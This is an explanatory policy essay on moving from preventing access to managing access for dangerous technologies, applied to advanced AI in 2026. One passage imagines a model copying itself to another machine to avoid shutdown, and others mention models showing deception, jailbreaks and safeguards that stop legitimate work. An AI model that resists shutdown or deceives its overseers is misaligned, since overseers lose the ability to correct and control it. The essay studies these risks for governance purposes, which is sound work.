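# From preventing access to managing it: how policy on a dangerous technology changes, and what advanced AI would need

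## What prevention and managed access are

When governments, or sometimes the companies that make a technology, decide that it is too dangerous for just anyone to have, they can try to keep it from nearly everyone (prevention) or let many people have it on conditions (managed access). The rules for two deadly microbes show how much these policies differ in practice.

Many laboratories once kept stocks of variola virus, which causes smallpox. They began giving them up in 1977, and by the end of 1983 only two centres, in Atlanta and Moscow, held any known virus, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). The Russian stock later moved to Koltsovo, in Siberia. A university cannot get its own sample. According to CDC, the US public health agency that runs the Atlanta site, the World Health Organization (WHO) oversees all research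 on the virus, and one of its committees reviews the proposals each year. WHO teams inspected Koltsovo in November 2025 and Atlanta in April 2026.

American universities, companies and public laboratories routinely work with *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, under the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register, the FBI checks the records of each person who will handle the material, and the programme must approve every transfer in advance. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people across all the agents it regulates. Inspectors made 196 visits that year. Laboratories reported 273 possible releases, none of which led to illness, and the programme's statistics show no thefts. This is a good record, but it is weak evidence of what the rules prevent, because thefts would probably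 be rare under looser rules too.

The smallpox rules are a prevention regime, which aims to keep a technology or capability from everyone except a very few holders. Other writers call this denial or nonproliferation. The anthrax rules are managed access, which lets many users have a technology under controls such as vetting, limits on use, monitoring and the power to withdraw access. Open release makes a technology available to anyone, and its maker keeps no control over it afterwards. Security researchers did this with fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until it breaks.

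Prevention, managed access and open release lie on one range, with no sharp boundaries between them. A scheme that admits a dozen laboratories is close to prevention, while one that admits anybody with a passport and a credit card is close to open release. As a rough test, a competent stranger who applies with a good reason will almost always be refused under prevention but usually accepted, with conditions, under managed access.

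### Six points of comparison

| | Prevention | Managed access |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No use beyond a very few holders, often with no end date | Wide legitimate use, with misuse kept rare |
| Thing controlled | The item: stocks, materials, equipment, copies | The users, their purposes and their conduct |
| Who must prove what | Anyone seeking an exception must show that the work cannot do without the item | Applicants must show who they are, what they want it for and that they can keep it safe |
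| Running cost | Policing everyone outside, plus the benefits forgone; grows as the item gets easier to make | Vetting, inspection and monitoring; grows with the number of users |
| Typical failure | A leak or an independent copy, with few defences behind the barrier | A bad applicant gets in, an approved user turns, or a safeguard fails; honest users get blocked |
| Reversibility of a mistake | Rules can loosen later, but the lost years of benefit do not come back | The gatekeeper can cut off access, but cannot take back what a user has learned, made or copied |

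Whether a regime can last depends largely on what it controls. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. Effective regimes have mostly focused on physical assets. Inspectors can locate and count stocks of uranium or viruses, but someone can copy a computer file and leave the original in place.

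Managed regimes differ in how much proof they require and how much discretion the body granting access has. The select agent rules require fairly little of individuals. The FBI checks applicants against grounds for refusal listed in a statute, and in 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and turned away 18 people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a more demanding scheme, which gives security professionals fuller use of the AI company's models. A firm that wants to use the models for offensive testing needs an accreditation or a track record, and Anthropic keeps sole discretion to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

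Prevention needs few inspectors when only two laboratories have access. Its main burdens are the lost benefits to people who would have used the technology well and the effort of stopping everybody else. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Managed access burdens every user, every year. A US presidential order on select agents, reproduced by CustomsMobile, records the concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. The order told agencies to identify a top tier of select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, so that the heaviest requirements could apply to fewer laboratories.

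Managed access fails more often than nonproliferation, but usually in smaller ways. Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and if one technical advance gets around that chokepoint, a society with no other defences is exposed all at once. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that do research, lists some of the ways managed access fails: people circumvent access controls, automated filters make errors, and human review can become perfunctory. It proposes layering the safeguards so that the failure of one does not expose everything.

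### What pushes a regime from one to the other

The most obvious pressure to move from prevention to managed access is a technology's legitimate value. The more good uses it has, the more people lose when governments restrict it, even if the danger stays the same. When only a few specialists want a technology, refusing everyone else blocks few good uses. Smallpox research, for example, has narrow aims (better antiviral drugs, safer vaccines and better tests), and two laboratories can do the work. By contrast, the US government restricted the export of encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, but online banking and shopping turned out to need the same mathematics, and courts and officials rolled the restrictions back. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that restricting AI's development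 and spread impedes beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

The falling cost of copying makes prevention fail, whatever anyone thinks of the benefits. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for a policy. The first is the frontier, meaning whatever is most advanced at the time. Building the most advanced AI keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can do it, and a government can keep track of them. The second is a fixed-capability target, which restricts a set level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching any set level drops quickly once somebody has reached it, so the number of people to watch keeps growing.

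To show where this leads, Toner imagines a world in which the uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control becomes both more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner argues that AI does.

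Toner says it often takes a couple of years for a capability to go from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing only a high-end gaming chip. Kapoor and Narayanan say that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. These estimates measure different things, since a model that anyone can download may still need costly machines to run. Both leave some time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which defenders can use. Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer.

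The third pressure is that defenders often need the same tool that attackers want. Even under the smallpox regime, scientists use live virus to develop drugs against it. In computer security the overlap is almost total, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search their own software for flaws. They found more than 10,000 serious ones, and in June the company extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Under strict prevention, those flaws would have remained for others to find.

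Kapoor and Narayanan extend the argument with the example of fuzzers, tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers improved security even though attackers could always get them, partly because defenders can inspect their own systems more closely than attackers can. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that there was a period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Equal access may therefore favour defence in the long run but still lead to a few bad years first.

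A technology's growing value and defenders' need for it are reasons to give more people conditional access. Cheap copying, however, weakens both managed access and prevention, because people who can get an uncontrolled copy elsewhere don't need to apply. Managed access therefore suits the period when many people have good reasons to use a technology but few can yet make it themselves.

### The AI terms

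A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at a given time. As better models appear, an older model loses this label but remains just as capable.

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. Training a frontier model requires a huge computing cluster, but the weights are files, and copying them costs very little by comparison.

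An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer cannot undo the release. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) adds that the developer and the authorities can no longer see who is using the model and for what. With hosted access, the model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and users send requests to it over the internet. The operator can log those requests, limit them or stop answering, which is what makes managed access practical for AI.

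Kembery and colleagues break access into three choices: who gets it, which parts of the model they can reach, and what they may do with those parts. A developer might let the public chat with a model, let selected researchers train it further, and let a government institute inspect its inner workings. They argue that restricting access too tightly also causes harms, including lost uses, delayed safety research and power concentrated in few hands.

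Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping people cause harm. Developers train the model itself to refuse some requests. They also monitor accounts and add classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that label requests or answers as safe or harmful and can block the harmful ones. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards can also disrupt legitimate work. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI warned the safeguards on its Astra model might pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

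A developer can't simply leave out a model's dangerous abilities, mostly because they come from the same skills as its useful ones. A model that is good at reading and writing code is also good at seeing where code breaks. Suppose a hospital's security staff ask it to find a weakness in the software that holds patient records, and to prove it is real by showing how an intruder would get in. A criminal planning to extort the hospital could send the same request, word for word. Only the staff have permission, but the text of the request may not show that. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this dual use (usefulness for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes) as the reason the company's public models block most cyber work.

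Blocking both requests stops the criminal from using this model against the hospital, but it also denies the hospital's staff a tool they need. Kapoor and Narayanan count hospitals among the places that are under-defended. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that healthcare organisations were among those that joined Anthropic's scheme in June. The alternative to blocking both requests is to learn something about the user from outside the conversation. A trusted-access programme does this by vetting users and giving those it approves capabilities withheld from the public.

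Biology has the same overlap, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that broad suppression of dual-use abilities could impede medicine, public health and defensive research. But the model is less decisive in biology because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives governments other places to intervene.

### AI in late 2026

By late 2026 more than a billion people used AI, while developers held back its most dangerous capabilities or released them in stages. OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In June, at the Trump administration's request, the company had limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government approved, but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The same day, Anthropic announced that its Mythos 5, which a government order had forced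 offline, could return for a small group of defenders (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk, followed in September. OpenAI planned to release it broadly but kept the strongest cyber features for a small group of testers, and Fried notes that the company admitted the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work. In October Anthropic opened its vetted programme with three levels of access. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

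### The steps of the transition

A government or developer that is considering the move from prevention to managed access has these jobs to do:

1. Choose between prevention, managed access and open release for the technology in question.
2. Estimate when prevention will stop being worth its cost.
3. Choose what to control. For AI the main candidates are chips, model weights and hosted use.
4. Decide who gets access, and on what terms.
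5. Monitor use and block misuse.
6. Build defences while access is still restricted.
7. Set up institutions that can run the regime.
8. Bargain with other countries, offering access in return for safeguards.
9. Widen, narrow or withdraw access as the evidence changes.

Governments do not always take them in this order. In June 2026, US officials were approving individual customers for GPT-5.6 Sol while the federal framework for vetting such models was still unfinished, as O'Brien reported.

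## Choosing between prevention, managed access and open release

Few people who argue about AI policy hold a position that matches only one of the three options. The best-known plan to stop dangerous AI from spreading includes a vetting scheme for scientists, and two leading critics of prevention accept that restrictions may help for a while. People in the debate differ more over whether they mainly fear people misusing AI, AI systems that act harmfully by themselves, or the governments and companies that would control access.

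### Prevention

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect China and other great powers to have advanced AI, and they would use deterrence to restrain them. Terrorists are less predictable, so the plan limits their access with controls on chips and model weights, and with safeguards on the models that companies offer to the public.

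Hendrycks and colleagues propose controlling chips, which they call compute security, by keeping track of every advanced chip. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also calculate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if moved to a forbidden country. Hendrycks and colleagues chose chips partly because officials can count them and partly because computing power matters so much to a model's performance. They report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

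They want information security that would stop a well-funded terrorist group, or an employee who believes all AI should be free, from stealing or leaking the weights, but they don't try to keep out the best state hackers. That could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, and they say at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They think publishing the weights of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival state, because terrorists could use the published model too, and nobody could take it back. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

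The safeguards include trained refusals, filters and "know your customer" checks like those that banks run. They amount to managed access, since a virologist who proved a legitimate need could use abilities withheld from anonymous accounts, and would lose that access after trying to get around the safeguards.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants something much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades. It would end when, for example, researchers had succeeded for years at alignment, which means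 making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

The treaty would count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they need neither.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid new training at a scale developers had already passed. People could keep using existing models. To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

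A cap on training would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without asking permission. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. Its drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

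Scher and colleagues would accept such drawbacks because no one could undo the failure they fear. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that governments regulate nuclear plants strictly over far smaller risks. Developers cannot yet explain why a model made a particular choice. Nor can they reliably stop jailbreaks, which should be easier than controlling something smarter than its makers. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would forgo real benefits and that the political will for it does not exist. They also wanted the halt to come before anyone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, because after that governments would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for Astra in September 2026 suggests that it may already be too late for that, at least for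 cyberattacks.

Such a treaty has little historical precedent. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The great powers gave up biological weapons when they had nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union broke the convention, which had no inspections. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once the technology began to look workable. AI also makes inspection harder. Inspectors can count missiles without making them less useful, but cyberweapons depend on secrecy and would lose most of their usefulness if a state let inspectors list them.

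Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore revive the 1940s idea of an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for controlling nuclear energy, concluded that a system relying on inspection offered "no prospect of security" and proposed international ownership instead. Under a monopoly, monitoring would not need to be as invasive, presumably because any rival project would be a violation and inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. But countries would give up some sovereignty, and powerful states tend to fear that a rival will take control of such a body. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, verified limits or ordinary nonproliferation is most feasible. Nonproliferation has the strongest precedent because it requires the least from the great powers. Whether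 other countries would tolerate it depends partly on whether they can benefit from AI without getting the technology itself.

### Managed access

Hosting a model makes that kind of sharing possible. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) starts by observing that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool for certain purposes without giving them the information.

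Holding back part of the information does not work nearly as well. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot called DialoGPT whose answers were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users couldn't get it to work at all, while others found replacement code online and could use the full model. Shevlane thinks the problem is general because people who know enough to use a technology well usually know enough to misuse it.

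Structured access needs controls on use, such as vetting and rules about purpose, and controls that stop users from escaping those rules by retraining the model, altering it in other ways or rebuilding it. Companies that make DNA to order have similar control, because they can screen each order and customers never handle the machine that makes the DNA. The developer of a hosted model can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. This is perhaps the best argument for managed access over prevention or open release, because nobody can forecast a new technology's effects well, and a developer who manages access can change the terms as those effects become clear.

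A gatekeeper can also set stricter terms for more dangerous tools. In computer security, this is called differential access. A developer promotes its weaker tools to as many defenders as possible, manages access to stronger ones by vetting users, and denies access to the most dangerous by default. A few defenders still get access to these, such as the companies that maintain the most widely used operating systems. If the developer shut out every defender, they would all be unprepared when an attacker stole the model or built an equivalent. The drawback is that large, well-staffed firms qualify most easily, while a water utility or a school may be an easy target with nobody on staff who could use the tool.

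### Open release with resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that controlling a model can make it safe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they give the example of an attacker who uses AI to trick an employee into handing over a password. The attacker asks for a summary of someone's public posts and then for a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model has no information that would distinguish this email from marketing. They conclude that the main defences belong at the point of attack, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, that means controls on materials and equipment.

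In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They think that denying access to advanced models makes things worse. If most products run on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees have the deep access that safety research needs.

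Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend open release only "cautiously", and they don't say that developers should publish everything. They group measures by whether each would still help if AI turned out to be far more dangerous than they expect. Early-warning systems and whistleblower protection would still help, but open release might not, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore want governments to be ready to change course.

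AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation, on which much of the case for prevention rests. Nuclear nonproliferation works as an export cartel whose members control enriched uranium and plutonium, which other countries cannot easily get without them. The closest equivalent in AI is chips, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers into China, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker chips. Even a crude, old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, so a free model slightly behind the best is good enough for most purposes, including criminal ones. The commentary favors building on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization instead. But the FDA must approve a new drug before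 a company can sell it, so an AI policy based on the FDA could end up closer to managed access than to open release.

The case for openness is also political. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* calls open-weight models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism. The operator of a hosted model can log a dissident's questions or close the account, but nobody can do that to a model running on the dissident's own computer. Even companies that sell hosted access accept part of the case for openness. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, which leaves the hard question of what to do about models that do have them.

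*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay free to download. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with credentials could download its weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank vet their users. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

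Vetted downloads look like the weak part of this plan. As Shevlane points out, people who receive information can pass it on, and a single leak would turn a restricted download into an open release. The thresholds also need wide agreement. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher overall on benchmarks.

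### Toner's argument and the reply to it

Toner shares most of the fears behind prevention. She agrees that AI could soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that current defences would not reliably stop them. She rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent models with these abilities from spreading. These abilities are fixed-capability targets, so a ban would work less well each year as they became cheaper to reproduce.

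She makes an exception for policies aimed at the frontier. Export controls cannot stop someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who builds the clusters needed for frontier training, which may require hundreds of thousands of chips. She also does not apply the argument to AI systems that might escape human control. Societies have long dealt with people misusing dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, so she is much less confident that they could adapt. She supports delaying the spread of a new capability to lengthen the adaptation buffer. Even with that delay, she is not optimistic about our chances if several new dangers arrive within a few years.

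One reply is that prevention need not last forever. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" to malicious use and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner takes them to want to deny access indefinitely, but on this reading they and Toner differ mainly over how strictly to restrict access in the meantime.

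MIRI's treaty points to a deeper reply, which is that a capability starts to get cheaper only after somebody has reached it. If nobody trains a model that can design a new pathogen, nobody can make a cheap copy of that model, so a cap on the frontier also holds back every fixed capability beyond it. Costs fall largely because of research, which governments could also restrict. Scher and colleagues accept that without such restrictions, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

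I find no flaw in this reply's logic, but a halt would work only if nearly every country joined, and it could not help with abilities that downloadable models already have.

### Where the positions part

The choice depends largely on whether anyone can deny access at all. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. It adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. American rules alone therefore cannot keep these abilities scarce. China might restrict its own developers, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) finds that the Chinese government has not decided. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping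 AI secure and controllable. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which would bind law-abiding firms but do little about a criminal who downloads one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

Estimates of how long denial could last range from months to decades, mostly because they assume different amounts of cooperation. Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation gains a few months at most. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that only a global agreement could hold for decades. Whether a few months' delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders do with it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*,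 would put off the choice by avoiding heavy regulation now while spending almost without limit on the government's ability to regulate later. They consider a treaty ban unrealistic and undesirable, but they reject leaving everything to the market, arguing that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so even this strategy has to start well before the danger is obvious.

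The two sides also disagree about whether defences will keep up with attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to favour defenders in computer security, as fuzzers did. Scher and colleagues reply that even if defenders win eventually, there may be a period when attackers can use models to break into systems that haven't been repaired. They also think it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would produce at least one catastrophic technology with no workable defence. Both sides could be right about different fields. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, while a new vaccine takes far longer to reach people. This difference favours wider access for cyber defenders and tighter limits on biological capabilities, even within the same model.

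The sharpest disagreement is over whether the main danger is misuse or the model's own behaviour. **Vetting users does nothing about a model that acts harmfully on its own.** The FBI's checks on anthrax researchers make sense because a bacterium can't act on its own intentions, so the danger lies in what people do with it or fail to contain. But suppose a hospital's approved security team, all with clean records, asks a model to repair a server, and the model copies itself to another machine to avoid being shut down. A model could also do this inside its developer's data centre, before it had any customers.

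Other measures might help against loss of control, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat separately from misuse. They propose cutting models off from outside networks, watching them for signs of deception and having people review their work. One advantage of hosting a model is that the operator can switch it off, provided that someone notices the problem in time and the model has not already spread elsewhere.

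Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at lesser tasks. Scher and colleagues see similar behaviour as evidence that developers cannot control what they are building. A government that finds Scher and colleagues more convincing needs to limit what developers train and run, however well it vets their customers.

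Finally, somebody has to decide who gets access, and each side distrusts the other's choice. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop: at open weights, at approval of every new model, or at limits on where researchers may travel. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but they consider the present course more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Shevlane points out that a company can host a model while regulators or another outside body make the final decision about who uses it.

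## Estimating when prevention stops being worth its cost

Governments that restrict a technology need a way to tell when the restriction is no longer worthwhile. A short calculation shows which facts matter most.

### A break-even test

Start with a case in which denial works perfectly, so that the technology brings the wider public no benefit and no harm. Switching to managed access lets legitimate users in, but somebody has to pay for the vetting and monitoring, and some misuse will get through. Managed access does better than denial when

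sB − C > (1 − d)mH

where, for a single year:

- B is the benefit if every legitimate user had unrestricted use
- s is the share of that benefit that survives the conditions
- C is the cost of running the scheme
- m is the number of serious attempts at misuse
- d is the share of those attempts that the safeguards stop
- H is the harm that one successful attempt does

As an example with invented numbers, suppose B is $10 billion, the conditions preserve 80% of it (s = 0.8), the scheme costs $0.5 billion a year to run, and there are 20 serious attempts at misuse a year. The left side is then $7.5 billion. If the safeguards stop 95% of attempts, one succeeds in an average year, so managed access is worthwhile if a success does less than $7.5 billion of harm. If they stop 99%, one succeeds about every five years, and the break-even harm rises to $37.5 billion.

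Going from 95% to 99% cuts the number of successful attacks by a factor of five, so strict vetting can be worth a large loss of legitimate use. Even if reaching 99% meant turning away so many honest users that s fell to 0.4, the strict scheme would still do better than the looser one whenever a successful attack cost more than $5 billion.

Denial rarely stays perfect. Suppose half of the attackers can get an equivalent that nobody controls, such as a downloadable model or a product from a country with no export rules. They will use it whether or not the government opens access to its own version, so opening access adds only the misuse by the other half. The break-even harm therefore doubles.

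| Attackers who have an uncontrolled equivalent | Break-even harm if safeguards stop 95% | Break-even harm if safeguards stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| Half | $15 billion | $75 billion |
| Nine in ten | $75 billion | $375 billion |
| All | No limit: denial prevents nothing | No limit: denial prevents nothing |

Uncontrolled copies also weaken the case for managed access over open release. In the example, open release would save the running cost of managed access and recover the benefits that its conditions block, together worth $2.5 billion a year. If no uncontrolled copies exist, managed access stops 19 attacks a year, so it is worthwhile if an attack does more than about $130 million of harm. Once nine in ten attackers have a copy, it stops only about two attacks a year, so an attack would have to do more than about $1.3 billion of harm to justify it.

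These calculations assume that legitimate users avoid the uncontrolled copy, perhaps because it is illegal or comes without support. If they use it freely, managed access gives them little they don't already have, and B shrinks.

### Where the test breaks down

For some dangers, such as human extinction, nobody can give a sensible figure for H. If H has no upper limit, even a tiny chance of a successful attack outweighs everything else in the formula.

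The formula also treats each year as a fresh choice, but a government that opens access may not be able to restrict it again. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Countries that refuse inspections may later relent, for example, but Barnett thinks creating a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it could take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

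Barnett therefore recommends steps that sacrifice relatively little today and would let governments restrain AI later. If the worst case is irreversible, such steps can be worth taking even when the yearly calculation favours wider access.

Safeguards can also fail all at once. A jailbreak that works for one attacker may work for every attacker who learns of it. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, and a developer's safeguards stop every attempt for 19 years and none in the twentieth. The safeguards have stopped 95% of attempts overall, but all 20 successes come in the same year. Twenty simultaneous attacks on hospitals would probably do more than 20 times the harm of one, because patients could not be moved to nearby hospitals.

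Nobody can measure m or d well, either. With 20 independent attempts a year, safeguards that stop 95% of attempts have a 36% chance of stopping all 20, and safeguards that stop 99% have an 82% chance. A year without a failure is therefore weak evidence about which figure is right, although the break-even harms differ by a factor of five. Officials may also never hear about some attempts, and attackers change their methods once they learn what gets blocked.

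The errors so far mostly make managed access look better than it is, but leaving the benefits of defensive work out of B makes it look worse. When Project Glasswing's partners repaired the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, everyone who used the repaired software also benefited. If such work prevented another $3 billion of damage a year in the invented example, the break-even harm with 95% protection would rise from $7.5 billion to $10.5 billion.

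### How fast an AI capability gets cheaper

How long denial can last depends largely on how much it costs to make and run an equivalent of the restricted technology. The price of running a model and the computing power needed to train one are both falling fast for what Toner calls a fixed capability. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year.

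*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the newest estimate of running costs, finding that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains the method, which was to fix scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, then find the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, roughly a 725-fold fall (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

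Costs fall fastest just after a capability first appears. *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cites the same research and reports that the cost of matching a new record drops by 66% a quarter at first, or about 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows after two years. Since the most dangerous abilities tend to appear in the most capable models, planners who assume the 13-fold rate may underestimate how quickly the cost of those abilities will fall.

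Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got a lower figure. They calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the amount of text it processed and produced by the lowest price any provider charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the best-value models. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. After they allowed for cheaper chips and looked only at open-weight models, where competition leaves little room for profit margins, about a 3-fold yearly improvement remained, which they attribute to better algorithms.

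Test scores may exaggerate all of these declines. Developers can train for the tests, and they often make cheap models by distillation, training a small model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on tests. None of these studies measured the cost of carrying out an attack.

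Running costs matter to an attacker who already has a suitable model. An attacker without one has to train one, and estimates of how fast training gets cheaper are much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing power needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Researchers have few data points because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used, and models soon get near-perfect scores on any one test.

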